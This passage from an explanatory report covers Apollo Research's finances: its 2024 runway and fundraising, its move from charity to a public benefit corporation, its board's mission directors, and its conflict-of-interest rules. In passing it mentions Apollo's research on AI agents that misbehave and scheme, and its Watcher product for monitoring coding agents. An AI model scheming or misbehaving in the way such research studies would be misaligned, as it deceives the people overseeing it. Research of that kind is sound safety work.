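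- Pooled funds, including those run by Longview Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and Founders Pledge. The staff argued that fund managers have more time and expertise than most donors, and that one large grant is easier for an organisation to process than many small ones.

Open Philanthropy warned readers not to treat the suggestions as a list of its strongest grantees, since staff had chosen many of them because they suited individual donors. Apollo's absence from the list is therefore not a judgment of its quality, but it is relevant to individual donors. Someone with a few thousand dollars to give in December 2024 had a clearer reason to choose the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where donations were being matched, or Horizon, which needed more varied funding, than to choose Apollo.

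### What Apollo needed by the end of 2024

Apollo Research was not in financial trouble. It reported an average runway of nine months in the second half of 2024, above its six-month minimum, and spending within 3% of budget in each of the first three quarters. It probably had about 20 staff, including five recent hires. At the 2023 cost of $200,000 per employee, it would spend about $4 million a year, and a nine-month runway would mean it held about $3 million. Both figures are rough estimates.

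Apollo lacked predictable income. It was looking for philanthropists who would commit at least $1 million and keep giving, but had not found them. Its leaders were still spending a lot of time on fundraising, which left less time for research and management, and they wanted to hire more people and pay them better. A one-off gift would have helped less than its size suggests, because it is risky to hire a senior researcher on money that may not come again.

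Commercial income was growing too. Apollo had two commercial contracts by May 2024, and in December it listed governments and leading AI companies among its paying clients. In 2025, Apollo was one of 11 grantees that together received more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies. An equal split would have given Apollo about $450,000, but the grants may have varied a lot.

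Apollo Research's donation page also asked people giving through Rethink Priorities to send an email earmarking the gift as "funds for Apollo Research", and promised that the full gift would reach Apollo. Donors from that period should keep the email, since their receipt may not mention Apollo.

Apollo had expected to leave its sponsor within 6 to 12 months of launching. In December 2024, it announced that it would leave in the next quarter and that leaving would save money. It also said that a new body, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, had gained US non-profit status. A donor reading that update would reasonably have expected Apollo to continue as a charity.

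### From charity to company

In 2023, Apollo had mixed feelings about becoming a company. It preferred to have philanthropists or governments fund all its work, so that its financial incentives matched its safety goals. It was unsure whether a for-profit organisation could fully serve its mission, and it thought that trying to maximise profit from audits or interpretability tools would create "obvious perverse incentives". It would consider becoming a company if philanthropy fell short and it had a product that both sold and improved safety. In the Manifund application soon afterwards, it planned to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within a year.

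Apollo Research (2026) gave more confident reasons when it made the change. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo thought a non-profit would struggle to keep up. It also thought safety work had to grow much larger, and expected a large market for it. The announcement does not mention a shortage of donations, although Apollo had struggled to find long-term donors a year earlier. It does not discuss the perverse incentives from 2023 either, but some of the new arrangements deal with them.

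One is the board, where Apollo reserved the third seat, and the sixth once the board reaches that size, for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Mission directors hold a third of the votes on the current three-seat board and would hold the same share with six seats, so the other directors can outvote them unless Apollo's rules give them a veto. The first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already one of Apollo's official advisers in 2024, so he knows the organisation well but is not a complete outsider.

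Apollo also sold shares to investors who, it said, understood and supported its mission. The venture firm 50Y led the round. The new company then bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. The non-profit intends to spend its remaining money on its mission, for example on the science of scheming or on building up the field of evaluations. People who donated in 2023 and 2024 helped pay for the work behind that intellectual property, so they can fairly ask how much the company paid and who now decides how the non-profit spends its money.

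Taking money from AI companies creates a separate problem, which predates the change. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out rules for handling it. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, and it refuses any fee that depends on the result. It does not accept separate grants or investments from companies whose models it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

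These rules are sensible, but a company that dislikes a report can still decline to hire Apollo again. The AI Safety Fund grant is also close to the kind of funding Apollo now refuses. It does not break the rules because it came through a fund with industry backing rather than directly from a company, and it came before Apollo published them.

Apollo has one useful protection in its latest work with OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its embedded team's work. Readers should at least be able to find out if OpenAI withholds something important.

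Sales of Watcher could make Apollo less dependent on AI developers, because any business that uses coding agents might buy it. They also create a new conflict of interest, because Apollo publishes research on how AI agents misbehave and now earns money from customers who worry about that misbehaviour. There is no sign that this has affected its findings, but its conflict-of-interest rules cover the organisations it evaluates and not its financial interest in demand for Watcher.

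### Whether Apollo still wants donations

When Apollo became a company, it expected philanthropy to keep paying for part of its governance work and some of its research. It has not made a general appeal to donors since. In May 2026, it described a new office in San Francisco, with three staff and plans for more than ten by the end of the year, and a second about to open in Washington. It advertised jobs and Watcher but did not ask for donations, although it had done so in both of its 2024 updates.

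Donors who still want to give should ask Apollo which legal entity would receive the money. A gift to the company would not normally qualify for charitable tax relief, and Apollo had not decided the non-profit's future when it announced the change. The instructions to pay Rethink Priorities date from before the split. Donors should also ask for a specific project that neither investors nor customers would pay for. Governance research is the most plausible candidate, since it produces nothing to sell and Apollo has said it still relies partly on philanthropy.
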